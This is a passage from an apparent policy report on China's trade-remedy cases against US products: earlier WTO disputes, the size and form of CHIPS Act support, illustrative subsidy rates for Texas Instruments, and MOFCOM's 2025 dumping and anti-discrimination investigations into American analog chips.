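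Both accounts are partly right. The duties had reached their normal five-year limit and the Chinese industry had not asked for an extension, but extending them would have been awkward with a second defeat approaching. Umejima thinks the litigation prevented an extension, but also that the case showed how a government can keep a poorly founded duty for five years by using every stage of the WTO process.

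The car duties began in December 2011 and expired in December 2013. The panel's report did not come out until May 2014, and the carmakers received no refund because WTO remedies apply only to the future. Mitchell and Prusa (2016) argue that this makes it "almost impossible" for the WTO to discourage opportunistic duties of this kind.

The chicken duties lasted longest of the three. The WTO adopted its first ruling against them in September 2013, about three years after they began, but China kept duties in place until it also lost a compliance case. When it lifted them in February 2018, it criticised the US for using the WTO's dispute system while blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, as Inside U.S. Trade's *China jabs U.S. for using WTO dispute settlement* reported. The Appellate Body can no longer hear appeals, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the ruling unresolved.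 American chipmakers could therefore expect even less help from the WTO than the steelmakers got.

### Polysilicon, the closest parallel

Polysilicon is purified silicon used to make solar cells and, at higher purity, chips. Making it, like making chips, requires expensive plants, and Chinese producers were expanding quickly when they sought protection from American rivals. The politics also resembled those of the chip investigation. The United States had put duties on Chinese solar panels, and the law firm Foley & Lardner's commentary *Trade War Continues* described China's response as "viewed by many as retaliation". According to pv magazine's *China responds with polysilicon duties*, reports of the final Chinese duties came hours after a US announcement about widening the American ones.

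The polysilicon subsidy investigation, which concerned federal and state aid to American producers, added very little to the duties. TaiyangNews' *China Extends Anti-Dumping Duties On US, South Korean Polysilicon* gives American subsidy rates of 0 to 2.1 percent and dumping rates of 53.3 to 57 percent. Together with the corrected steel rate of 3.4 percent, these subsidy rates suggest that a chip case based on subsidies alone might have produced a small duty, though the result would depend on each company's awards and sales.

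MOFCOM has extended the polysilicon duties twice. It opened a review of the subsidy duty in January 2019 and published the ruling a year later (MOFCOM, 2020). The second extension runs for five years from 14 January 2026, according to EnergyTrend. When it ends, the subsidy duty will have lasted 17 years.

### Sorghum, the case MOFCOM dropped

MOFCOM opened the sorghum case without a petition on 4 February 2018. The subsidy part concerned American farm support. Caixin Global's *China Abruptly Ends Anti-Dumping Probe Against U.S. Sorghum* (2018) reported that imports of American sorghum, which Chinese farmers feed to pigs, had risen from 317,000 tonnes in 2013 to 4.76 million in 2017, while the price fell 31 percent. On 17 April MOFCOM issued a preliminary dumping ruling that required importers to pay deposits of 178.6 percent. DW's *China stops US sorghum probe* reported that this threatened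 to halt a trade worth about $1.1 billion a year.

A month later, in its notice of 18 May, MOFCOM (2018) ended both investigations and promised to refund the deposits in full. It said duties were not in the public interest because more expensive feed would hurt pig farmers, who were already struggling with low pork prices. But the head of its trade remedy bureau, Wang Hejun, maintained that the imports had harmed Chinese growers.

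The farmers' costs were real, but MOFCOM could have foreseen them when it imposed the deposits, so trade talks better explain the timing. Bloomberg, quoted in Farm Policy News' *China Lifts Sorghum Tariffs, Agrees to Purchase More U.S. Goods*, reported that China dropped the sorghum case as the two countries sought to resolve their dispute, and Washington suspended planned tariffs on Chinese goods within days. MOFCOM could give a similar public-interest reason for dropping a chip case, since Chinese manufacturers buy the chips.

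### Are these cases bargaining tools?

The sorghum case is the best evidence that China used these cases as bargaining tools. The timing of the polysilicon duties and the thin petition in the steel case also suggest that commercial injury was not always the main concern. But a case can be retaliatory without being a bargaining tool. To bargain with duties, a government has to be willing to give them up in exchange for something, and China did not visibly do that in the other four cases. The steel and car duties expired, and the chicken duties ended after a legal defeat.

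The polysilicon duties outlasted two trade deals. MOFCOM extended them in January 2020, within days of China signing the "Phase One" trade agreement with the United States, and again in January 2026, less than three months after Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea. A desire to protect Chinese producers explains the extensions better than bargaining does. The sorghum case may have been easier to drop because no Chinese company had petitioned for it.

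China says it uses trade remedies lawfully and with restraint. Three WTO defeats weaken the first claim, although Prusa and Vermulst call the American record in such disputes "dismal" and suspect that Washington chose its claims in the steel case carefully to protect its own methods. The claim of restraint has more support. By their count, China was the target of almost half of the world's anti-subsidy cases from 2006 to 2011, and of almost three-quarters of those the United States brought. China was targeted by trade remedies far more often than it used them.

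## The US chip subsidies at issue

Any anti-subsidy case would have centred on the CHIPS Act, which the Chinese industry association named in its January 2025 statement. Most of the act's grant money went to makers of advanced chips, and about a tenth went to makers of older ones.

Texas Instruments, the main target of the Chinese complaint, had received none of its $1.6 billion grant when MOFCOM made its statement, though it had already saved $588 million through the tax credit. The whole grant amounts to a subsidy rate of roughly 1 percent when measured against the company's 2024 sales, about the minimum for imposing a duty. Including the tax credit the company expects would raise the rate to 5 or 6 percent.

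### What the CHIPS Act provides

The CHIPS Act provided $50 billion for programmes that the US Commerce Department manages. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, divides this into $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. The department can use up to $6 billion of the factory money to support loans and loan guarantees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

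After the department announces a grant, the company spends its own money first, and the department reimburses it in stages as it finishes buildings, installs equipment and reaches minimum levels of output. Some of the first projects will not be complete until 2033.

The tax credit has no such stages. In January 2025 it was worth 25 percent of what a company spent on a factory for chips or chipmaking equipment. A company that spent $1 billion could take $250 million off its tax bill, or collect cash if it owed less than that. Companies do not compete for the credit, and Congress set no limit on the total.

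Congress reserved $2 billion of the $39 billion for mature-node chips, after a shortage of these cheap older chips had halted car production in 2021. It also barred recipients from significantly expanding their chip production in China for ten years after an award, and the department can demand the grant back if they do. Recipients may still add mature-node capacity there if it mainly serves the Chinese market. *Chips Act* (2026), a news page from the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES, reports that in November 2025 American lawmakers were also advancing a ten-year ban on recipients buying Chinese chipmaking equipment.

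These conditions help explain why Beijing sees the act as directed against China and not only as industrial policy, but they do not affect whether the money is a subsidy.

### The $280 billion figure

The Chinese association's figure of $280 billion is roughly the size of the whole CHIPS and Science Act, and most of that money is not for chip factories. About $174 billion is for public research in general, including human spaceflight, biotechnology and experimental physics, according to doc.surf's *CHIPS and Science Act*. Congress authorised much of this science spending without funding it, so later budgets had to provide the money.

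The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and the CHIPS Act* lists $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion for factories. The factory money is 14 percent of the association's figure.

The tax credit comes on top of that and has no ceiling, so total support for chipmaking is higher. But factory support would reach the association's figure of $280 billion only if companies claimed $241 billion in credits, which at 25 percent would require $964 billion of qualifying investment. By comparison, Samsung's planned factories in Texas, a very large project, had an estimated cost of $37 billion.

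The association may have made this mistake innocently, by taking a common shorthand literally. TechTarget, an American technology publication, also refers to "the $280 billion CHIPS Act".

The gap is even wider between the $280 billion figure and the subsidies relevant to a complaint about older chips. By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies. The Congressional Research Service calculates that about 59 percent was for advanced processors and similar logic chips, and 20 percent for advanced memory. Only 10 percent was for current-generation and mature-node chips, which is about $3.1 billion, or around 1 percent of $280 billion.

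A Chinese petition could have added state-level aid to the list, as the electrical steel petition did. Texas alone had promised Samsung $520 million by September 2025, according to DIGITIMES. Such aid might increase a particular company's rate, but it would not bring the total close to the association's number.

### Awards to makers of older chips

Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries have by far the largest grants among American makers of older chips. GlobalFoundries manufactures chips that other companies design, many of them for cars, communications equipment and defence. The table also includes makers of power chips, which control electric current, and some foreign-owned companies with American factories. It lists maximum amounts, and the last column gives the status in mid-July 2026.

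| Company | Award | Preliminary terms | Final award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments | $1.61 billion | 16 August 2024 | 20 December 2024 |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.59 billion | 19 February 2024 | 20 November 2024 |
| Polar Semiconductor | $123 million | 13 May 2024 | 24 September 2024 |
| Bosch | $225 million | 13 December 2024 | Between August 2025 and July 2026 |
| Powerex | $3 million | 8 November 2024 | Between August 2025 and July 2026 |
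| Wolfspeed | $750 million | 15 October 2024 | None |
| Microchip Technology | $162 million | 4 January 2024 | None |
| Analog Devices | $105 million | 16 January 2025 | None |
| X-Fab | $50 million | 6 December 2024 | None |
| SkyWater Technology | $16 million | 6 December 2024 | None |

Preliminary terms do not entitle a company to money. The department still has to examine the project and agree on a contract, so more than $1 billion in the table was still a proposal in July 2026. By then, Microchip had waited two and a half years. Analog Devices, a close rival of Texas Instruments, received its preliminary terms on the day MOFCOM made its statement.

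The Texas Instruments grant supports two new factories in Sherman, Texas, and one in Lehi, Utah, which are part of an investment of more than $18 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces CHIPS Incentives Award with Texas Instruments* (2024). When it announced the award, Texas Instruments (2024) said it also expected $6 billion to $8 billion from the tax credit. The credit would be worth about four or five times as much as the grant.

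Texas Instruments received little of the grant at first. Its annual report for 2025 lists no cash proceeds from the CHIPS Act for 2024. The first $75 million came in the third quarter of 2025, the company told investors at the time. By 30 June 2026 it had received $630 million, or 39 percent of the maximum, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing with the US financial regulator.

By April 2026, the department had paid out $13.1 billion of the programme's $31.2 billion in grants. Intel received $7.865 billion of that, leaving about $5.2 billion for all other recipients. GAO does not give separate figures for GlobalFoundries or Polar. It counts 24 completed milestones at 11 companies, with 125 still in progress.

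### What changed after January 2025

In March 2025 President Trump told Congress that it "should get rid of" the act and argued that tariffs were a better way to attract factories. Congress instead raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent in a tax and spending law enacted on 4 July 2025. Texas Instruments says the higher rate applies to investments that enter service after 31 December 2025. A factory qualifies only if construction begins before 31 December 2026, so new projects will soon be ineligible unless Congress extends the deadline.

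The administration also tried to renegotiate the grants. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that "4% or less" of a project's value seemed a more appropriate share for the government to pay. The Texas Instruments grant is about 9 percent of the company's $18 billion investment. The GlobalFoundries grant is about 12 percent of the $13 billion investment that NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, lists for the company's sites in New York and Vermont. Both companies still had their full awards in July 2026, when the Congressional Research Service reported finding no factory award that the department had publicly withdrawn or cut. The memory maker Micron got an additional $275 million after promising to invest more.

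The department amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026, according to GAO. Some amendments dropped requirements about childcare for workers, and others moved deadlines. The department also began asking for shares in return for money, which it had not done for the original awards.

In the most important case, the government agreed in August 2025 to release $8.9 billion to Intel and took 9.9 percent of its shares. About $5.7 billion came from Intel's factory grant, and the rest from a separate programme for secure defence chips. In exchange, the department dropped the remaining construction milestones from Intel's grant and treated the projects as complete because the company had already spent enough on eligible costs. GlobalFoundries said the same month that the government had taken no stake in it.

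The large cancellations were in research, where the department cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion out of an $11 billion budget. These included $7.4 billion for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national chip research centre. By July 2026 the department had spent only about $507 million of the research money. A Chinese petition that relied on the act's original totals, even the correct $52.7 billion, would therefore have greatly overstated the support.

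### Would each form of support count as a subsidy?

Grants are the easiest form of support to classify as subsidies. They are direct payments reserved for the chip industry and its suppliers, so they meet the tests of financial contribution, benefit and specificity.

The size of the benefit is a little less certain because many grants came with a profit-sharing clause, which requires the company to pay the government a share of any profits above an agreed level. By July 2025 the department had negotiated such clauses for 27 of its 40 projects. A company could argue that MOFCOM should subtract the value of that obligation from the grant, but the argument would be hard to win before any payment fell due.

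Loans also count, but they matter little here. Only two of the first 19 companies received loans, totaling $5.5 billion, and the Texas Instruments award is entirely direct funding.

The tax credit is a financial contribution too. MOFCOM could probably establish that it is specific, because only makers of chips and chipmaking equipment can claim it. Washington's best defence would be that any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim the credit, including Taiwanese and Korean ones, and that officials do not choose the recipients. Part of the credit also works much like a grant, since Texas Instruments received $260 million of it in cash in 2025.

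Intel's subsidy is hard to measure because the WTO agreement and the Chinese regulations value share purchases differently. Intel gave the government shares that GAO says were worth $8.9 billion at the time, the same amount the government agreed to release. On those figures, the deal may have turned much of a grant into something close to an ordinary share sale, reducing Intel's subsidy under WTO rules. MOFCOM could still count the full sum under the Chinese regulations. A dispute over Intel's shares would have little effect on the Chinese analog chipmakers' case, because their complaint was not about Intel.

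Whatever form a subsidy took, MOFCOM could count only the government's contribution, not everything a company gained from a new factory. Texas Instruments' new plants use 300-millimetre wafers, and the company says chips made on them cost about 40 percent less than those made on 200-millimetre wafers. The grant helps pay for the move to larger wafers, but the lower production cost is not itself a subsidy.

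### A subsidy rate for Texas Instruments

The rates below are an illustration, not a forecast of what MOFCOM would find. They use the method described earlier, without interest.

Texas Instruments has a grant of up to $1.6 billion for its factories, and it had sales of $15.64 billion in 2024. Spread evenly over ten years, the full grant would be worth $160 million a year, or 1.02 percent of 2024 sales. The grant alone would therefore barely exceed the 1 percent minimum.

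The subsidy rate is much higher with the expected tax credit included. If the credit is worth $6 billion, total support comes to $7.6 billion, or $760 million a year, and the rate is 4.9 percent. If it is worth $8 billion, the rate is 6.1 percent, and China could charge a duty of about six cents on a one-dollar chip.

The result depends heavily on the assumed ten-year life. Texas Instruments depreciates machinery over 5 to 10 years and buildings over up to 40, according to edgar.tools' *Texas Instruments Inc PP&E Disclosure* (2026), which reproduces data from the company's annual report. The table spreads the same money over different useful lives, still using 2024 sales.

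| Asset life | Grant only | Grant and $6 billion credit | Grant and $8 billion credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.0% | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 40 years | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

If the assumed useful life is much longer than ten years, the grant alone is too small to justify a duty. A 40-year life is unrealistic for a whole chip factory because so much of the money goes on equipment. Machinery made up about 60 percent of the original cost of the company's property at the end of 2025. A five-year life would favor a petitioner as much as a 40-year life favors the company, because it assumes that the buildings wear out as quickly as the machines.

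The rate also depends on which sales MOFCOM counts. If MOFCOM assigned the whole grant to analog chips, it would divide by analog sales of $12.16 billion, and the grant's ten-year rate would rise from 1.0 to 1.3 percent. The rate would rise much further if MOFCOM counted only sales from the three new factories while they were still starting up.

All of these rates assume that the company receives everything it expects. In a case covering 2024, MOFCOM would have found that the company had received the $588 million from the tax credit but none of the grant. Spread over ten years, the credit gives a rate of only 0.4 percent, too low for a duty. But investigators often count a tax saving entirely in the year the company receives it, which would make the rate 3.8 percent. For a petitioner in January 2025, the tax credit was therefore much better evidence than the grant, and the case could have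 depended on whether MOFCOM spread the credit over ten years or counted it all in one.

A petitioner's position improved as the money arrived. Texas Instruments received $2.66 billion in grant payments and tax credits from 2024 to the end of June 2026. Texas Instruments' *TI reports second quarter 2026 financial results and shareholder returns* (2026) lists sales of $19.45 billion for the twelve months to the end of June 2026. One-tenth of the support received equals 1.4 percent of those sales. The company had also recorded $2.16 billion in CHIPS Act support that it had yet to receive.

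The larger tax credit will probably add only modestly to this. Texas Instruments is near the end of a six-year building programme and plans to spend $2 billion to $3 billion in 2026. Even if all of that qualified, the extra ten percentage points would be worth $200 million to $300 million. But equipment bought earlier and put into service after 2025 can also qualify for the larger credit.

Texas Instruments' accounts provide a check on these estimates. The company subtracts CHIPS Act support from the cost of its factories and equipment, which lowers the depreciation it records each year. This reduced its costs by $159 million in 2024 and $353 million in 2025, equal to 1.0 and 2.0 percent of sales. The 2024 figure is almost the same as the ten-year estimate for the grant only by coincidence, because the 2024 figure also includes the tax credit and depends on which assets were already in use.

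The same accounts show a saving of only $45 million for 2023, when the company made the price cuts that angered its Chinese competitors. The company received no cash benefit from the act that year, according to edgar.tools' *Texas Instruments Inc*.

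## The cases China opened in September 2025

Chinese chipmakers filed a formal petition in July 2025, complaining about American prices, not subsidies. MOFCOM responded by opening an anti-dumping case on 13 September. The same day, on its own initiative, it opened an anti-discrimination investigation into US measures against China's chip industry. There is no sign that it opened an anti-subsidy case on American chips between January 2025 and early December 2026.

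China opened both cases a day before trade talks in Madrid, according to Feng's *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was about to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng. The United States had just added 23 more China-based companies to its trade blacklist, according to Bloomberg's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025). MOFCOM's spokesperson said that blacklisting the companies so close to the talks raised questions about American intentions, according to Xinhua's *China launches anti-dumping probe into certain U.S. analog IC chips* (2025).

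The blacklisting cannot have prompted the dumping petition, which MOFCOM had already received on 23 July, according to MLex's *China's Mofcom launches anti-dumping probe into certain US analog IC chips* (2025). But it may have influenced when MOFCOM opened the case, since the normal 60-day limit would have allowed it to wait until 21 September. Even in explaining the dumping case, MOFCOM began with American export controls before turning to chip prices.

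### The anti-dumping case

The Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, a provincial body, filed the petition on behalf of the Chinese industry. The petition named four American producers: Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Broadcom and ON Semiconductor. It alleged a dumping margin of about 300 percent (Ma 2025, *US chip companies such as Broadcom allegedly dumping in China*), which was the association's figure and not a finding by MOFCOM. At that margin, a chip sold for $1 in China would have a normal value of $4.

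The case covers two kinds of analog chip: commodity interface chips, which carry signals between parts of a system, and gate drivers, which switch power transistors on and off. According to the research firm Bernstein, the interface chips include parts for CAN, a network that links the electronic units in a car, and for RS-485, a wiring standard common in factories. 陳 (2025) summarised Bernstein's analysis for the Taiwanese news site cnyes.

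Only chips made at 40 nanometres or above are included, which leaves out part of the mature-node range. The consultancy Sinolytics thinks the threshold matches the strengths of Chinese factories and so limits the disruption to Chinese buyers.

The formal case was far narrower than the January complaint, which had been about "mature process chips" in general. *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market* (Wei Zhongyuan, 2025) put the business that Chinese firms might gain at about 2.5 billion yuan, or $350 million. China's total chip imports in 2024 were worth about 1,100 times as much. Bernstein estimated that the products under investigation made up 11.4 percent of revenue at Texas Instruments, 10.2 percent at ON Semiconductor and 7.8 percent at Analog Devices. Since China accounts for about a fifth of sales at Texas Instruments and ON Semiconductor, Bernstein expected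 the case to cost them a low single-digit percentage of revenue at most.

The narrow scope probably helped the petitioner. It needed support only among makers of these two product types and had fewer prices to compare, though the two types still include many different designs.

MOFCOM set 2024 as the period for examining dumping and 2022 to 2024 for examining injury. Texas Instruments' May 2023 price cuts therefore count towards the injury claim, as do the petition's figures of a 37 percent rise in imports and a 52 percent fall in their prices over the three years. But the dumping margin depends on what the companies charged in 2024.

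American companies had until 3 October 2025 to register as interested parties, according to *China Initiates Antidumping Duty Investigation into Analog Chips*, by the US Commerce Department's Office of Trade Remedy Compliance. The office advised them to register because this gave them access to the case records and the right to submit evidence.

On 22 October MOFCOM issued questionnaires for foreign producers and exporters, Chinese producers and Chinese importers. Global Times' *Chinese Commerce Ministry distributes questionnaires for anti-dumping probe* (2025) reported that the companies had 37 days to answer, which put the deadline at 28 November. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the same date.

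The questionnaire asked American companies about their sales in China and how their costs and profits there compared with those at home, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Seeks Sensitive Data From US Firms in Semiconductor Probe* (2025). A chipmaker would be reluctant to give such figures to a government that is promoting its competitors. But if it did not answer properly, MOFCOM might well use the petitioner's figure of 300 percent instead.

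The Busan truce came on 30 October, a month before the answers were due. MOFCOM's normal deadline for finishing the case was 13 September 2026, which a full six-month extension would have moved to 13 March 2027.

### Which chips count as American

A duty in this case would apply to chips that originate in the United States, whichever company sells them. A chip's origin is not obvious, because a company may design it in Texas, have the wafer processed in Taiwan and the chip packaged in Malaysia.

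Under China's origin regulations, reprinted by the Chinese chip-industry news site ijiwei, a product made in several countries comes from the one where it last changed substantially. The basic test is whether work there moved it into a different tariff category. If that test does not capture the change, officials can also consider the value added or the manufacturing steps.

On 11 April 2025 the China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members how to determine a chip's country of origin. Origin depends on a change in the first four digits of the tariff code. Turning a blank wafer into chips changes those digits, but packaging does not, because bare and packaged chips are both in category 8542. A chip therefore comes from the country where the wafer was processed. The association advised importers to declare that location whether or not the chip was packaged, according to *Regarding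 the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025).

The notice came in the week that China announced a 125 percent tariff on all American imports, so the industry association that issued it was probably thinking of tariffs rather than dumping. The association cannot make customs law, but its notice relied on existing customs rules of origin, which China also uses for anti-dumping duties.

Texas Instruments is heavily exposed under this rule because it makes about 90 percent of its wafers itself, mostly in the United States. It has five wafer factories there, and Analog Devices has three, according to a count by ijiwei (集微网). A gate driver from Texas Instruments' factories in Texas would count as American even if the company packaged it in Malaysia, but the duty would not apply to the same design made at one of its factories abroad.

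TrendForce's *China's New Chip Origin Rules Could Benefit Qualcomm, AMD* (2025) reported that Qualcomm and AMD could avoid China's tariffs because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes their chips. TSMC also has factories in Arizona and Washington state, and chips made there would not avoid the tariffs. Of the four companies in the dumping petition, Broadcom relies most on outside manufacturers, so a duty might not apply to many of its products.

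The rule also affects European companies that the petition did not name. By ijiwei's count, Germany's Infineon has six wafer factories in the United States and the Dutch company NXP has four. If any of these factories make interface chips or gate drivers that fit the definition, the duty would apply to those chips too.

A company can avoid the duty by processing its wafers for the Chinese market outside the United States, whereas the CHIPS Act pays it to build factories at home. Chen made a similar point about the origin rule and tariffs in *Chip war*, writing that the rule could undermine Trump's plan to bring manufacturing back to America.

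Cheaper ways of avoiding a duty are risky. The law firm Han Kun, in *商务部双轨反制出击* (2025), warned that packaging or relabelling a chip in a third country does not change its origin, and that a false declaration could break customs law. Small design changes may not work either. On 4 September 2025, after its first anti-circumvention investigation, China extended an anti-dumping duty on American optical fibre to a closely related type. MOFCOM had concluded that exporters were slightly altering the product to avoid the duty.

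### The anti-discrimination case

The second case had no petitioner and did not require one. Under the version of the Foreign Trade Law that applied before March 2026, Article 7 allowed China to respond when another country imposed discriminatory bans, restrictions or similar measures on its trade. Articles 36 and 37 allowed MOFCOM to investigate such measures through questionnaires, hearings and site visits, or to commission others to do so. MOFCOM did not have to calculate a margin or prove material injury to a Chinese industry.

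MOFCOM's Notice No. 50 (2025) lists four groups of American measures:

- tariffs imposed since 2018 on Chinese goods, including chips, under Section 301;
- export controls since 2022 on chips and chipmaking equipment, and limits on Americans' work on Chinese chip projects;
- restrictions under the CHIPS Act on business and investment in China;
- guidance from May 2025 against using advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend, and against using American AI chips to train Chinese AI models.

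A final clause adds any other discriminatory measure affecting the chip industry, from design to materials. The notice mentions the CHIPS Act only for the conditions attached to its funding, not for the funding itself, which the Chinese industry had complained about in January.

The US government had 30 days to request consultations, and anyone affected had the same time to comment. MOFCOM said such an investigation normally takes three months. This one would have ended on 13 December 2025, but MOFCOM could extend it.

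The possible remedy was much less clear than in the dumping case. MOFCOM promised "corresponding measures" that would depend on "actual circumstances". Global Trade Alert, a project that tracks trade policy, classifies the measure as "instrument unclear".

The best guide to how an anti-discrimination case proceeds is China's first, against Canada, which Han Kun describes in detail. Canada had announced tariffs of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars and 25 percent on Chinese steel and aluminium. MOFCOM opened an investigation on 26 September 2024 and ruled against Canada on 8 March 2025. It objected that Canada had aimed the policy at China from the start, had given Chinese companies too little chance to respond and had applied the tariffs only to Chinese goods.

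From 20 March, China charged tariffs of 100 percent on Canadian rapeseed oil, oil cake and peas, and 25 percent on seafood and pork. It matched Canada's tariff rates but applied them to different goods. After a ruling against the United States, China could likewise have chosen American farm products instead of chips.

Han Kun also sees the investigation as a way to gather evidence that China could use to draw up a list of countermeasures on chips and that Chinese companies could use in lawsuits. This seems plausible, because many of the American measures were already public, so MOFCOM had little need for an inquiry to identify them.

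### No anti-subsidy case on the public record

The Office of Trade Remedy Compliance's *Foreign Trade Remedy Proceedings Against U.S. Companies*, last updated on 25 November 2026, is the best single check on whether China opened an anti-subsidy case. It lists only one Chinese anti-subsidy proceeding, a review of existing duties on n-propanol, an industrial solvent. China's most recent new anti-subsidy case on any product appears to be the August 2024 case on European dairy, which led to final duties in February 2026, according to Global Trade Alert.

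The public record is incomplete. The American office says its list is not comprehensive, and the analog chip dumping case is missing from both its current and terminated cases. The WTO's *Countervailing Initiations by Reporting Member* lists 18 Chinese anti-subsidy cases since 1995, compared with 398 American ones, but ends on 30 June 2025. China has since sent the WTO a report on its anti-subsidy actions in the second half of 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency*. That report and MOFCOM's own case register would be the most authoritative sources to check.

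Still, China could hardly have kept a subsidy case against Texas Instruments quiet, since the procedure includes a public notice and contact with the US government, and the case would have been major news.

There is no sign of a new case in October 2026 either. Ahmad's article dates from 17 January 2025, though a copy saved in October 2026 could give the impression that China had just opened a case. According to the American list, MOFCOM ended two dumping cases on American goods that month, one on X-ray tubes for CT scanners and the other on a type of nylon.

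MOFCOM opened two more investigations into American policy on 27 March 2026, but they were trade barrier investigations, which examine foreign practices said to obstruct Chinese trade. They cover, among other things, limits on high-tech exports to China and on trade in green products. Xinhua's *China extends trade barrier probes into U.S. actions to Dec. 27* (2026) does not mention chip subsidies among the practices under investigation.

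### Why dumping and not subsidies?

The public statements about the September case do not explain why the petitioners left out subsidies. One likely reason is that an anti-dumping duty could be much larger than an anti-subsidy duty. The petition alleged a dumping margin of about 300 percent, while Texas Instruments' full grant equals roughly 1 percent of its sales, or 5 to 6 percent with the expected tax credit.

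China's dumping duties are also much higher than its subsidy duties in the n-propanol case, at about seven times the rate. The dumping duties on the American solvent are 254.4 to 267.4 percent and the subsidy duties are 34.2 to 37.7 percent, according to Xinhua's *China to extend anti-dumping, anti-subsidy tariffs on US NPA imports* (2026).

But the n-propanol case also weakens this explanation. It shows that MOFCOM can find a large subsidy rate, and that Chinese producers can get both kinds of duty on the same product. The five earlier cases against American goods also combined dumping and subsidy claims. The prospect of a high dumping duty explains why the chipmakers complained about prices, but not why they left out a subsidy claim that could have raised the total duty.

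The dates of the grants better explain why no subsidy case accompanied the dumping case. A subsidy case would probably have covered 2024, as the dumping case did. Texas Instruments received no grant money that year, Analog Devices had not reached preliminary terms, and Broadcom and ON Semiconductor are not among the makers of older chips with announced awards. The petitioners would have had to accuse four companies of benefiting from a grant programme that had not yet paid any of them for these products.

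The petitioners could have relied on Texas Instruments' tax credit instead, but whether it was large enough to justify a duty depended on how MOFCOM calculated it. They would also have needed evidence of what the other three companies had received.

Evidence is probably a weaker reason than it first appears. A dumping petition needs price data, some of which Chinese chipmakers can collect from customers and distributors. Much of the evidence on the CHIPS Act was public, so the petitioners would have found it easier to prove that the subsidies existed than to show that they were large enough to matter in 2024.

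Beijing may have had two reasons to prefer a dumping case, though both are guesses and neither appears in MOFCOM's statements. A subsidy case requires prior consultations, which would have given Washington advance notice just before the Madrid talks. It would also have invited comparisons with China's own support for its chipmakers.

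## Whether US chips harmed Chinese chipmakers

Cheap American chips probably did hurt Chinese makers of analog chips in 2023 and 2024, mainly because Texas Instruments cut its prices to win back customers. US subsidies explain very little of this. Texas Instruments began cutting prices before it had received any money under the CHIPS Act. The benefit it recorded in 2024 was about 1 percent of its sales, while the Chinese industry complained that prices had halved.

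The size of the harm is harder to judge because most of the detailed figures come from the Jiangsu Semiconductor Industry Association, the petitioner in the dumping case. By 2026, American, European and Chinese chipmakers were all raising prices.

### The petition's figures

When MOFCOM opened the case, it repeated the association's claim that imports rose 37 percent and their price fell 52 percent from 2022 to 2024, but called these figures preliminary evidence from the applicant. According to Ma, the association counted 1.159 billion imported chips in 2022, 1.299 billion in 2023 and 1.59 billion in 2024, and put their average share of the Chinese market at 41 percent.

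TrendForce's *China Opens Analog Chip Dumping Probe Against TI, Broadcom and Others* (2025) adds that the American share of imports rose from 47.81 to 62.14 percent. It calls this a share of all China's analog chip imports, but the numbers are far too small for that, so the share must cover only the interface chips and gate drivers in the case. If the association measured the share in units, the figures also show how other foreign suppliers fared.

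| Imports of the two chip types | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the United States | 1.16 billion | 1.59 billion | +37% |
| From other countries (calculated) | 1.27 billion | 0.97 billion | −23% |
| Total (calculated) | 2.42 billion | 2.56 billion | +6% |

American suppliers sold 431 million more chips in 2024 than in 2022, while suppliers in other countries sold about 297 million fewer. More than two-thirds of the American gain could therefore have been sales taken from other foreign companies. The 37 percent rise in American sales greatly overstates the number of sales Chinese chipmakers could have lost to imports, although lower prices could still have hurt them.

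Outsiders cannot easily check these numbers against customs records. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce opened consultation on anti-dumping investigation* (2025) lists the chips under tariff code 85423990, a catch-all category that includes many other kinds of chip. The association must therefore have used another source or made its own estimate.

S&P Global's *Mainland China Launches Review of US Semiconductor Exports* (2025) found that Chinese imports of American analog chips reached a record in July 2025, 324.9 percent above a year earlier, though they were still small overall. The association filed its petition that month. But a single month is weak evidence, especially in a year of sharp tariff changes, and July 2025 falls outside the 2022 to 2024 period that MOFCOM is examining for injury.

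### What an average price can hide

The average price can fall without any chip becoming cheaper. Suppose China imports equal numbers of a complex gate driver at 4 yuan and a simple one at 1 yuan. The average price is 2.50 yuan. If the simple chip's share of units then rises to 90 percent, the average drops to 1.30 yuan, a fall of 48 percent, although neither price has changed.

Prices for individual parts suggest that a changing mix was not the main cause here. TrendForce, citing the Chinese trade press, reports that the price of a Texas Instruments interface chip used in cars fell 46 percent, from 2.10 yuan in early 2022 to 1.13 yuan in late 2024. Prices for two Texas Instruments gate drivers fell by 50 and 53 percent. These figures compare the same part over time, and they are close to the 52 percent average. However, they cover only three parts from a catalogue of more than 100,000, and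 whoever selected them may have looked for steep falls.

Part of the fall in prices since early 2022 was a return to normal, because chips were scarce then and prices were unusually high. A comparison with 2019 would show how much, and MOFCOM would need a similar comparison to judge whether American prices were abnormally low in 2024 or abnormally high in 2022.

The petition's figures also imply that American companies earned much less from these chips. The number of units imported rose 37 percent while the price per unit fell 52 percent, so the total value of the imports fell by about a third.

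### Is a 300 percent dumping margin plausible?

The association's headline figure of more than 300 percent combines two estimates for 2024, which TrendForce gives as 302.41 percent for interface chips and 458.51 percent for gate drivers. The second would mean that American gate drivers sold in China for less than a fifth of their normal value.

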